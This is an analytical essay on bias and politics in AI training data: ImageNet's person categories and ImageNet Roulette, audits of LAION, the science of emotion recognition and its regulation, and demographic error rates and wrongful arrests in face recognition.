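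Crawford and Paglen analyze a training set in three layers, the taxonomy, the classes within it and the individual labeled pictures, and argue that every layer is political. They first apply this method to JAFFE, a small set of photographs of Japanese women acting out emotions. ImageNet's taxonomy placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual" and "bisexual" under "sensualist", which treated a word about anatomy as a taste for pleasure. They compare this to the Library of Congress's old shelf class for gay and lesbian books. Among the classes, including one called "loser" presupposes that losers are a kind of person and that they look alike. Even a harmless word can be a strange label for an individual picture. One photograph of a dark-skinned toddler in tattered clothes, clutching a dirty doll, was labeled "toy".

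They conclude that training data can have no "neutral," "natural," or "apolitical" vantage point, and that deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones will not create one. If "political" only means that somebody chose the categories, then every training set is political, even one for fruit, and the word doesn't help distinguish bad labels from harmless ones. Their examples better support a narrower point. The ImageNet team treated all nouns alike, a kind of procedural neutrality that works well for apples but produced insults when the nouns described people.

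### How ImageNet Roulette worked

For the website, called ImageNet Roulette, Leif Ryge of Paglen's studio trained a classifier on only the person categories. He left out proper nouns and categories with fewer than 100 pictures, which left more than 2,500 labels. When a user uploaded a photograph, a face detector passed each face it found to the classifier. The user got the picture back with a box around each face and a label beside it. If the program found no face, it gave the whole picture one of the person labels.

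*ImageNet Roulette* spread quickly in September 2019. BBC News' *'Racist' AI art warns against bad training data* reported labels including "rape suspect", "spree killer", "newsreader" and "Batman". The last probably meant a British officer's servant rather than the superhero, since the makers had removed proper nouns. A saved copy of one user's results includes a judge advocate, a hatmaker, a neurosurgeon, two grinners and a "color-blind person".

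Some of what users saw came from the way the site worked, so Paglen's description of it as letting the training set "speak for itself" (Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*) is only partly right. Like the fruit classifier given a quince, the site had to choose one of the labels it was trained on. It picked the label with the highest score, and with 2,500 labels, the highest score could be just 1 percent. A user labeled a hatmaker learned almost nothing about ImageNet except that it had a category for hatmakers.

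An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests how unreliable ImageNet Roulette's labels were. They trained a newer classifier on 143 inoffensive person categories, with 700 pictures for each, and it correctly labeled 55.9 percent of new pictures from the same collection. ImageNet Roulette had many times more labels, some with far fewer training pictures, and its users' selfies came from outside the collection.

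The site's labels do reveal which categories are in the data. The site could not have called anyone a "rape suspect" unless ImageNet had a category of that name with at least 100 pictures of people in it. A single result was enough to show that such a category existed, which is what the makers wanted to show.

*Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works*, in BuzzFeed News, reports that its writer and his editor, both white men, got labels unrelated to race, while many people of color got only an ethnicity, sometimes in racist terms. Ruiz quotes a user who tried many kinds of pictures and only ever got one of four words for a Black person. *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*, in Smithsonian Magazine, reports that another user uploaded photographs of two presidential candidates and got "Buddhist" for Andrew Yang and "grinner" for Joe Biden.

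The pictures in ImageNet are probably why Black users were labeled by race and white users were not. The need to return some label doesn't explain the difference, and neither does the list of categories, since ImageNet also had one called "White". If people who caption photographs mention race more often when the subject is Black, search engines would have found many clear examples for "Black" and a poor mix for "White". This explanation is a guess, and the size of the difference is also a guess because users chose which results to post. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) treats the episode as an audit by users, but the episode had no planned sample, so it can't provide a rate.

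Gat (2019) objected that ImageNet was a collection of objects that nobody had meant for training face recognition. Crawford and Paglen also say that researchers typically used it for objects. Their classifier therefore showed what someone could build from the person categories, but they do not name a company or agency that had built such a classifier. They say that similar training sets have been used in many working systems. This is plausible for ImageNet as a whole but not established for the categories "failure" or "kleptomaniac".

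### Whether the competition left people out

Most of ImageNet's influence came through an annual competition in which teams tried to label pictures from 1,000 of the categories. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won easily with a neural network, and many researchers date the current era of AI from that result. Engineers who describe a model as "trained on ImageNet" usually mean the smaller set used in the competition.

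Crawford and Paglen are slightly wrong to state that the competition's categories did not include the person category. Yang and colleagues found three person categories among the thousand: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. None of them is offensive, so the mistake barely affects the essay's account of ImageNet. But the correct fact is less helpful to the essay's larger argument, because it means that most models described as "trained on ImageNet" never learned any of the insulting labels.

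The competition pictures still had problems unrelated to the category names. Many people appear in pictures of dogs, boats and swimwear. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane narrowed down the pictures with software, then checked them by hand and identified 61 that were pornographic or voyeuristic or otherwise exposed someone's body. A model can also learn a stereotype from pictures of objects if the people beside them differ from one object to another. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that most of the competition pictures came from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them made mistakes in line with racial stereotypes.

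### The removal of 600,000 images

On September 17, 2019, five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition in Milan that included their classifier, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove 600,040 pictures of people. By its own account, the team had started its study a year earlier, blocked downloads of the full set in January 2019 and submitted its paper in August. These dates make it doubtful that the removal resulted from the art project, though news reports presented it that way. The exhibition may have affected when the team went public. The two groups were also in touch, since Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of the team, in their essay. The team's announcement cites *Algorithms of Oppression* on bias in image search.

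Yang and colleagues tested the person categories in two ways. First, 12 graduate students marked each category as offensive, sensitive or safe, with instructions to err on the side of caution. Offensive labels were those such as slurs and profanity. Sensitive labels, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", could hurt someone if misapplied. According to Ruiz, 438 categories were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive.

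The second test was meant to find labels that a picture can't show. Online workers rated how easily each remaining word brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and Yang and colleagues recommended training only on words that averaged 4 or more. "Rock star" averaged 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20, while "epidemiologist" and "policyholder" also averaged below 4.

| Person categories | Number | Pictures |
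|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Passed both tests | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Only about one category in eighteen passed. The team that judged the original selection so harshly included two of ImageNet's creators, Li and Jia Deng.

Yang and colleagues admit that the second test is rough. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, presumably because many raters could picture their own, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other woman or girl. A classifier's accuracy is no better a guide. Their classifier recognized "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, 89 percent of the time, but it was detecting old artifacts that the workers had let through.

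Even the categories that passed both tests showed some groups far more than others. Yang and colleagues had workers describe the people in 100 pictures from each of 139 categories. Women were underrepresented overall, and dark-skinned people appeared in an average of only 6.2 percent of the pictures. The share was 66.4 percent for "rapper" and 51.9 percent for "first lady", the latter because Michelle Obama was First Lady when the team was collecting pictures. Yang and colleagues proposed a tool that would balance a category by leaving out some pictures of the larger group. They chose not to publish the description of each person, since a wrong guess about someone's sex or skin color could distress that person.

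In March 2021 the ImageNet team announced on its website (ImageNet, 2021) that it had removed 2,702 person categories, slightly more than the paper had recommended. About 130 remained. The team also released a version of the competition set with blurred faces, which worked almost as well as the original for training models to recognize objects.

### Whether removing labels answers the criticism

Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal as a first step but doubted that "technical debiasing" would resolve the deeper issues. One practical objection was that people had already downloaded the old version many times, and taking down the official copy does not change the models trained on it. Removal also makes those models harder to investigate, because researchers can no longer see what went into them. Crawford and Paglen kept a backup. Luccioni counts nine versions of ImageNet in *9 Ways To See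 A Dataset*, so naming only "ImageNet" in a paper may leave readers unsure which version was used.

The other objection is to classifying people by their appearance at all. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, call this "automated essentialism", the sorting of human identity into fixed categories from visual characteristics alone. On this view, a shorter and less offensive list of categories has the same fault.

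The ImageNet team accepts much of this criticism. In its announcement, the team warned that a "safe" label is only one that isn't offensive, and that inferring such a label from a picture may still be impossible, useless or unethical. But the team thinks some labeling of people is justified, for example in software that spots swimmers to protect them.

The category "swimmer" answers the strongest form of the objection well. Someone in a pool is visibly swimming, and a program that detects this makes no claim about what the person is like. Yang and colleagues suggest applying the same idea elsewhere, by replacing "basketball player" with a label for a person handling a basketball. The objection is much stronger against a category such as "mother". It passed both tests, but its pictures mostly show women holding children, so a classifier trained on them would tend to miss a mother at her desk.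 Removing the insults dealt with the most obvious harm but did not make the remaining categories accurate, and the team never said it would.

### Captions in place of categories

Most newer image models learn from pictures paired with text from the web, usually the short description that a site attaches to an image, rather than from a list of categories like ImageNet's. LAION, a German nonprofit, published a set of 400 million such pairs in 2021 and one of more than 5 billion in 2022. Developers used these sets to train versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Any word in a caption can work as a label, so nobody had to decide that "failure" should be a category. But this also means there is no fixed list to review, like the 2,832 entries that 12 graduate students read through for ImageNet.

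Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, audited nearly all of the smaller set. Their software found some 200 million people who appeared large enough to describe and estimated each one's sex and race. It labeled 42 percent as men and 35 percent as women, and could not determine the sex of the rest. The researchers then compared the people in all pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with the people in the whole set. In those pictures, the share of men was 57 percent higher than expected, that of Black people 51 percent higher and that of Middle Eastern people 206 percent higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22 percent lower.

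An increase of 206 percent roughly triples a group's share, so a group that made up 5 percent of the people in the whole set would make up about 15 percent of those in pictures whose captions contain crime words. The person in such a picture may be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer rather than a suspect, but a model trained on the pictures and captions can't reliably distinguish these roles. Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which models sometimes put pictures of men into crime-related categories.

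They also measured how much of the skew in the data reappears in the models. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the pictures captioned with that word. They then used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate images of up to 100 people for each word. The share of women in the training pictures accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the share of women in the generated images. Results for CLIP were similar. They did not retrain a model on altered captions, which would be the direct test, but this is much firmer evidence than an example of a bad label followed by an example of a bad output. For race, they had too few pictures of people who weren't white to reach a conclusion.

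A cleaned-up dataset can keep the same imbalance. LAION withdrew its larger collection in 2023, after researchers had found harmful material in it, and released a new version in 2024. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the new version and obtained 79,902 usable faces. One program classified 57 to 61 percent of them as male and another more than 70 percent. Both classified 50 to 60 percent as white. Girrbach and colleagues' much lower figure of 28 percent white is a share of all the people in their data, including the more than half to whom their software assigned no race. White people were a majority of those it did label. The part of the new version with multilingual captions was slightly more diverse in race and age than the English part, but even more male.

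Both teams had to sort strangers by race and sex from their pictures, which is what Crawford and Paglen object to. Girrbach and colleagues used seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes. When two people checked a sample of the racial labels, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the software. The team concedes that its labels describe how people look to others, not who they are, and shares them only on request. Using the labels despite these problems seems reasonable, because without some such labels nobody could have found that Middle Eastern people appear with words about crime three times as often as expected.

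The tools can also introduce errors. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report that men in the set look angry more often than women do, and that women look happy more often. They used a program that classifies expressions and matches human labels about 66 percent of the time on its standard test. If the program learned from pictures in which people had labeled men as angry and women as happy, part of this stereotyped pattern may come from the program rather than the images in the set.

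## Reading emotions from faces

Emotion recognition software labels a picture of a face with one of a few emotions, such as anger, happiness or sadness. Companies have sold it to employers who screen job applicants, to advertisers, and to schools that want to know whether students are paying attention. In the "Affect" chapter of *Atlas of AI*, Crawford argues that the software only matches the shapes of faces to labels, and that its makers present the match as a measurement of what people feel.

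### How the software scores a face

The program finds a face in the picture, without having to identify the person. It then measures the face, for example by locating the corners of the mouth and the inner ends of the eyebrows, though newer programs often learn directly from the pixels. A classifier trained on labeled photographs uses this information to score each emotion on a short list. Microsoft's list had eight entries: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise.

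Suppose the program returns 0.70 for anger, 0.20 for disgust and 0.10 for everything else. In many programs the scores have to add up to 1, even for a face that fits none of the labels. The 0.70 means that, of the available labels, "anger" best fits the training pictures this face resembles, not that the person is 70 percent angry.

The usefulness of the number therefore depends on where the labels came from. Affectiva, a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded volunteers through their webcams as they watched commercials. Workers based mainly in Cairo then labeled the videos by hand, according to Crawford. A program trained on these labels learns to match what trained strangers see in a face. Another company, Zenus, also trained its program on labeled faces, but its checks included live tests in which people reported how they felt (Scientific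 American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*). Asking people is the better check, although they can misreport their feelings.

### Ekman and facial coding

Crawford traces the labels to Paul Ekman, an American psychologist who argued that people everywhere show certain emotions with the same expressions. In the mid-1960s a research agency of the US Department of Defense gave him about a million dollars to study the question. Ekman later recalled that an official there had written the funding proposal for him. Crawford emphasizes the military funding, which helps to explain why the research grew but isn't evidence that the theory is wrong.

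In his early studies, Ekman showed people in several countries photographs of posed expressions and asked them to choose the matching emotion from a list. Critics objected that the list gave people a strong hint. The anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell added that people in different countries might agree because they had all seen the same films and magazines. To rule out this explanation, Ekman went in 1967 to the highlands of Papua New Guinea, where the Fore people had little contact with outsiders. The first trip went badly. Crawford's *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (2021) recounts that he had to work through translators and compared the process to pulling teeth.

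On a later trip, Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen told Fore villagers very short stories, such as one about friends arriving, and asked them to point to the photograph of the face that matched. Most chose the expected one, though many could not tell fear from surprise. Crawford says little about this result, which was Ekman's best answer to Birdwhistell.

In 1978 Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, or FACS, which breaks any expression into small muscle movements called action units. Raising the inner brow is action unit 1, and pulling up the corners of the lips is action unit 12. Learning the system took 75 to 100 hours, and coding one minute of film took an hour, so Ekman was keen to automate the coding.

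Crawford writes, correctly, that FACS gave machine learning a fixed set of labels and a way to measure faces, but the labels are for movements. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of its use in consumer research, points out that FACS contains no emotion terms. Getting from "brow lowered, lids tightened" to "angry" requires a separate set of rules, so a computer can code the movements perfectly and still be wrong about the emotion. The review found that some studies drew their conclusions about emotion in ways that did not agree with FACS.

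### What a match with a label measures

Crawford borrows one of her main objections from Ruth Leys, a historian of science who thinks Ekman's early method was circular. Ekman assumed his posed photographs were free of cultural influence because people everywhere recognized the emotions in them, and he explained this recognition by saying the photographs were free of cultural influence. Crawford finds the same problem in later training sets, many of which show people acting out emotions on request. She adds that even when the expressions are spontaneous, coders usually label them with a scheme Ekman developed from posed ones.

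She concludes that these systems do not measure inner states but "merely statistically optimize correlations of certain physical characteristics among facial images." The word "merely" is a little unfair, because many good instruments rely on a correlation. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature indirectly, through the height of its liquid. The problem with the emotion programs is that their makers usually test the correlation against labels other people gave the faces, while customers want to know what the people pictured feel.

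Customers can easily miss the difference. Crawford describes a conservative blogger who ran videos of Representative Ilhan Omar, a Somali-born Democrat from Minnesota, through commercial face and speech software. The blogger announced that her "lie score" was above her "truth baseline", and several outlets used this to call her a pathological liar. Without the software, the claim would have been just the blogger's opinion of a politician he disliked. This illustrates the appearance claim well, though one example can't show how many readers believed the blogger.

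### How often angry people scowl

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest review of the science. It covers more than 1,000 published findings on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and identifies three weaknesses in the evidence. People who feel the same emotion often move their faces differently (limited reliability), the same movement can accompany different emotions or none (lack of specificity), and researchers have not studied the effects of culture and situation enough (limited generalizability).

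Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the review, has said that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry (Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*). Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives the figure as 30 percent, and *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives it as 35 percent. The highest figure also counts partial scowls, which may explain some of the difference. A later analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 people found the predicted expression about 22 percent of the time across all six emotions (*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*).

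An employer who wants to detect anger also has to know how often people scowl for other reasons. If the person on camera in an office is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, Barrett's lower figure implies a scowl in 25 of those 100. If people who aren't angry scowl 10 percent of the time (a made-up number), because they are concentrating or squinting at a screen, that adds 90 scowls. A program that detects every scowl without error will then flag 115 moments, of which only 25, or 22 percent, involve anger. It will also miss 75 of the 100 angry moments. A better camera would not help, because the program already detects every scowl. With the figure of 35 percent, the share of correct flags rises only to 28 percent.

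Crawford calls the review "definitive" and says it found no reliable evidence that anyone can accurately predict a person's emotional state from the face. She leaves out its more moderate finding that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. So faces carry some information about feelings. That could be enough for an advertiser comparing two commercials across thousands of viewers, since many individual errors would cancel out, but it isn't nearly enough for deciding whether to hire somebody.

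Barrett and colleagues concluded that people do not reliably infer emotions from faces either, and they cite studies in which defendants who looked untrustworthy got harsher sentences. A company could fairly reply that its software should be compared with a fallible human interviewer, but it would have to run that comparison to make the case. According to Crawford's article, Ekman himself wrote to technology companies asking for evidence that their programs worked and got no answer.

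### Scores for Black and white basketball players

The encoding claim needs evidence that the programs treat some people's faces differently, because a list of six or eight emotions does not rank social groups. Lauren Rhue, a scholar of information systems, provided some in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). She ran official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. These portraits are easy to compare because the players are men of similar age, dressed alike and facing the camera.

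Both programs gave Black players more negative scores than white players. Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii, scored Black players as angrier even when both groups smiled equally. Microsoft's program scored them as more contemptuous, but only when the expression was ambiguous, and the gap closed as smiles widened. The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* also reports that some Black players were scored as angrier while smiling.

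Nobody asked the players how they felt, so the study can't show which scores were wrong. Some players may also have posed more sternly in ways that a measure of smiling doesn't capture. But that is unlikely to explain both patterns, and a simpler explanation is that the people who labeled the training pictures saw more hostility in Black faces. Checking this would require the companies to open their training data.

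The maintenance claim would need evidence that people lost jobs or got into trouble because of such scores. Crawford's closest example is SPOT, an airport program for which Ekman sold his techniques to the US Transportation Security Administration. It scored travelers on 94 supposed signs of stress, fear or deception. Crawford argues that travelers with bad experiences of police and border guards would tend to score higher, which is a plausible route to racial profiling. Government auditors criticized the $900 million program for its lack of scientific method. But officers watching the lines did most of the scoring, so SPOT is better evidence about the theory than about software.

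### Ekman's defenders and newer models

Psychologists who accept the theory of basic emotions explain the low percentages by saying that each emotion has a typical expression, which people vary or hide because of manners, self-control or local custom. On this view, an angry clerk who smiles at a customer is suppressing an angry expression. They may be right, in which case the low percentages don't refute the theory. But they are still a problem for the software, which can analyze only the clerk's smile.

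Newer evidence also supports some similarity in expressions across cultures. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to classify expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sports, in different parts of the world. However, the network had learned from people's judgments of faces, and the videos did not record what anybody felt. The study is therefore stronger evidence for shared patterns of expression than for the claim that a person's mood can be read from their face.

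General-purpose AI models can now label expressions without special training. In 2025 Benjamin Nelson and colleagues tested three of them on photographs of actors posing emotions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 matched the intended labels about as well as people did, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. A multimodal model, which handles pictures and sound as well as text, can also use the surroundings to interpret a face. Given a photograph of a grimacing woman with a race number on her chest, it can label her as probably exhausted rather than furious. This partly answers Barrett's complaint about missing context. But a test on posed photographs still measures agreement about what a face is meant to show, and a high score doesn't contradict anything in her review.

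### Lyons's objections

Michael Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, made the sharpest criticism of Crawford on this subject, though he shares many of her worries. He made the JAFFE photographs in 1996 with two psychologists, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. Crawford and Paglen used JAFFE to show how a training set works before they turned to ImageNet. Lyons thought their account of his work was wrong in nearly every sentence, although he opposes surveillance technology and had publicly doubted "mind-reading" machines years earlier.

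Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE's purpose was to help machines recognize emotions in new pictures. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) mainly objects that it was not made as a training set. He says his team wanted to test a mathematical model of how the brain's visual system represents faces. Ten women photographed themselves by remote control while watching their reflections, posing six expressions and a neutral face three or four times each. Sixty other women rated every picture on all six emotion words, and the team compared the similarities people perceived with those the model predicted. A visiting computer scientist later suggested training a neural network on the pictures. Other researchers then began using them as a benchmark, which surprised Lyons.

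He also objects to what Crawford and Paglen say JAFFE assumes, including that there are six emotions and that a face has a fixed relationship to a person's "true emotional state". The labels record the expression the team asked for, he says, and a file supplied with the pictures warns that expressions are never pure. The ratings bear him out. Only 25 percent of the fear poses got their highest rating for fear, and more of them looked like surprise or disgust. In a later study, 82 percent of Japanese participants saw anger in one of the anger poses, compared with 34 percent of Americans. (These numbers also help Crawford's wider case, since they show how badly a pose can travel between cultures.)

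Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, also defends Ekman. He writes that Ekman never claimed there are only six emotions. Ekman proposed six universally recognized expressions, alongside any number that vary by culture, and wrote that there may be thousands of facial expressions. Lyons mocks the inference from six categories to six emotions by noting that Barrett has run experiments with five expressions and a neutral face. He accepts that Ekman's views are contested but denies that they are discredited, citing a survey in which most emotion researchers accepted some of his main views. That correction is fair, but researchers can believe in universal expressions without believing that a webcam can detect them.

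Lyons's most serious objection is about consent. The women had agreed to let researchers use their pictures for noncommercial science. Crawford and Paglen exhibited more than a hundred of the images in Milan in 2019 without asking the women or the team, and showed the set again at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant. Visitors' photographs spread across social media, and a picture that clearly showed one woman's face went on sale at Getty Images. She was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her. Another woman's face was the icon of the essay's website for months, so it appeared whenever someone shared the link.

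The Prada foundation, which hosted the Milan show, told Lyons that the exhibition counted as noncommercial scientific research. He replied that it sold tickets and a catalog. Crawford said in an interview that people who recognized themselves could ask to have their pictures removed, but as Lyons points out, consent has to come before use. Lyons's argument is stronger, since the essay itself criticizes the collection of pictures of "unsuspecting people" and the artists could have blurred the faces.

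One of his smaller charges is that Crawford told a Netflix documentary, without any basis, that the research had military origins and funding. He also suspects that she and Paglen picked JAFFE because the claims they attributed to it were easy to refute, and he thinks they should have examined a company that sells emotion recognition. He doubts that better categories would make surveillance fair, because it favors the watcher whatever the labels are, and Crawford would surely agree.

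Crawford and Paglen do not seem to have answered Lyons in print. In November 2021 the journal that had republished their essay issued a correction. Its editor had removed the figure showing the JAFFE pictures, because of copyright and consent concerns, along with the sentence about the dataset's purpose. The web version kept that sentence. It has also always said that the expressions were "performed" and did not relate to any inner state, so Lyons is wrong if he means that Crawford and Paglen overlooked the posing.

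Crawford and Paglen's criticism fits many of the people who used JAFFE better than the people who made it. An engineer who trains a classifier on the pose labels and calls the result emotion recognition makes most of the assumptions Crawford and Paglen list. Lyons warned in 2007 that classifying these pictures was a different problem from recognizing emotions.

### The European ban and the vendors' retreat

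Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's reasons for the ban include the three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues named. The law also adopts Barrett's distinction between detecting a scowl and detecting anger. A program may report that someone is smiling, but it falls under the rules if it infers that the person is happy. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions, so a system that warns a drowsy driver is allowed.

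The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. They bar a call center from tracking its employees' anger through their voices or webcams, but allow it to track its customers' anger. The ban does not cover a program that guesses a worker's mood from the text of emails, because the Act's definition requires biometric data such as a face or voice. Outside work and school, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk but does not forbid it.

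A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. Regulators have had this power since August 2025, although many member states missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities that would use it. Hungary's regulator had already fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, under data protection law in 2022 for using software to analyze emotion in recordings of customers' calls.

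Some companies had already cut back on facial analysis. HireVue, which analyzes video interviews for large employers, dropped it in 2021 after criticism from scholars and civil rights groups, but still assessed tone of voice at the time. In 2022 Microsoft said it would retire the emotion scores in its face software, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. Amazon kept its emotion labels and tells developers that they describe only how a face looks, not what the person feels.

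## Mug shots, face recognition and the state

Crawford opens her chapter on data with several mug shots of one woman, taken over many years of arrests. The woman ages from picture to picture and looks injured in the last. The photographs belong to Special Database 32, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement, shares with researchers for testing face recognition. Unlike emotion software, face recognition is meant to identify people.

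The set consists of mug shots of people whom police arrested more than once and who have since died. NIST says it is meant to help the FBI and its partners refine their face recognition tools. Several pictures of the same person, taken years apart, make a good test because the tester already knows which ones match. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports that 47.5 percent of the photographs show Black people, who make up about 14 percent of the US population.

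Crawford objects that nobody asked these people or their families for permission. Someone under arrest can't refuse to be photographed, and the picture doesn't show whether a court later convicted or acquitted the person. She sees the mug shots as an early example of the AI industry's belief that "everything is data and is there for the taking". NIST has answered that it follows rules on human subjects when it uses other agencies' data, but this doesn't address consent. Keegan (2023) reported in *Special Database 18* that the agency had also kept mug shots of 1,573 people, 175 of them minors, for decades until he asked about them.

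Crawford is less careful about how the pictures are used. NIST calls the set a test corpus, but she moves from testing to describing mug shots as training data. Software doesn't learn from test pictures, so the racial makeup of this set can't affect the software unless a developer also trains it on the set. She also compares the use of mug shots in AI to the work of Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, who blended portraits of prisoners in search of a "criminal type". Face recognition compares one face with another without assessing anyone's character, which makes it closer to the work of Alphonse Bertillon, who invented the mug shot to help police spot repeat offenders.

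### How a program compares two faces

A face recognition program turns each picture into a template, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the face. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates. The program then scores how similar two templates are and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, points out that the system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy.

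Suppose an owner tests a program on 100 pairs of pictures that each show the same person twice and 100,000 pairs that each show two strangers. With the threshold at 2, the program misses one of the same-person pairs but wrongly matches 50 pairs of strangers. With the threshold at 3, it wrongly matches only two pairs of strangers but misses six same-person pairs. An airline that wants passengers to board quickly might choose the lower threshold, while a bank protecting an account might choose the higher one.

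Using the same match threshold for everybody is procedurally neutral, but the outcomes are unequal if photos of two different people tend to get higher similarity scores in one group than in another. The group with higher scores will then have more false matches.

### Error rates by group

The best-known figures on racial bias in face software come from *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested programs that label a face as male or female, not programs that identify people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The programs mislabeled at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women.

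The 34.7 percent is an error rate for labeling sex. A program that does this puts each face in one of two categories, as the fruit classifier does with apples and pears. A program that identifies people compares a face with other faces, and it can do this well even if it would be bad at guessing sex. So the figure doesn't show that police software confuses Black women with one another a third of the time, as people sometimes suggest.

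In 2019, NIST tested 189 face identification programs and found that most had different error rates for different groups. False matches were more common among women than men, among people from Africa and East Asia than among eastern Europeans, and among the very young and the old. Many programs had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others, though the gap varied greatly between programs. Some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on whose pictures the developers used.

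False matches and misses have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Misses depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned person, and a camera set too low for a very tall person photographs the face at a bad angle. False matches occur even between excellent photographs, and they can be more likely for a group with too few pictures in the training set. A police department can therefore reduce misses by buying better cameras, but it needs a better program or a higher threshold to reduce false matches.

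The newest figures, which Grother presented in June 2026, still show very large gaps between groups. He set one program's threshold to allow about three false matches in every 100,000 comparisons overall. When it compared Polish men aged 20 to 35 with one another, it wrongly matched about 1 pair in 16,000. For Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, the rate was about 1 in 200, and for Nigerian women over 65 it was 1 in 72.

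The last rate is more than 200 times the first, but the two groups differ in sex and age as well as origin. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was 1 in 1,550 for Ghana and 1 in 24,000 for Poland, about a fifteenfold gap. (Grother's slides give both 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 24,000 for young Polish men, without explaining the difference.) The program dates from March 2023, and others have smaller gaps, so these numbers are not a general error rate for police software.

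Overall accuracy has improved enormously. Grother says a recent leading program will find the right person every time, with exceptions such as twins, if the search picture is good and the database contains a good, fairly recent photograph of that person. The groups with the most false matches may well have fewer than in 2019 and still have many times more than everyone else.

### Searching a database

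A police search compares one picture with thousands or millions of others, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If f is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the database, the chance that a search for somebody who isn't in it produces at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

When the chance of falsely matching a person who isn't in the database is small, it is roughly N × f, where N is the number of photographs and f is the false match rate. Grother gives the example of a casino that keeps photographs of 500 known cheats and uses a program with a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching a cheat. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino will wrongly flag about five of them.

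In another of his examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from a second. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group and 1 in 10 million within the second, and nobody matches across groups. Suppose police run a thousand searches for people from each group, none of whom is in the database. The searches will produce about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second, so the first group makes up a fifth of the database but 96 percent of the false matches.

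Many detectives use no threshold, so their program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low the scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and the detective has to reject them all by eye. Grother warns that people are bad at comparing the faces of strangers and that software is far better at it. A detective who looks at the two pictures and accepts the computer's match adds very little evidence. An alibi or a phone record would be a much better check because it doesn't depend on what anyone looks like.

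### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor frame from the shop's security video to his old driver's license photograph. A detective then showed a lineup containing that photograph to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft.

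The lineup mostly repeated the evidence from the software match. The software had already searched for a man who resembled the thief, so anyone choosing by resemblance was likely to choose him too. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a lineup that directly followed one.

By August 2023 six people had publicly reported arrests of this kind, and all six were Black. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, especially since they include only people who came forward. Higher false match rates for Black people could explain the pattern, and so could the contents of police databases. In the mug shots used for NIST's 2019 study, Black men account for 48 percent of the comparisons between two pictures of the same person. Someone with many arrests can count many times in that figure, but it does show whom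 police photograph repeatedly.

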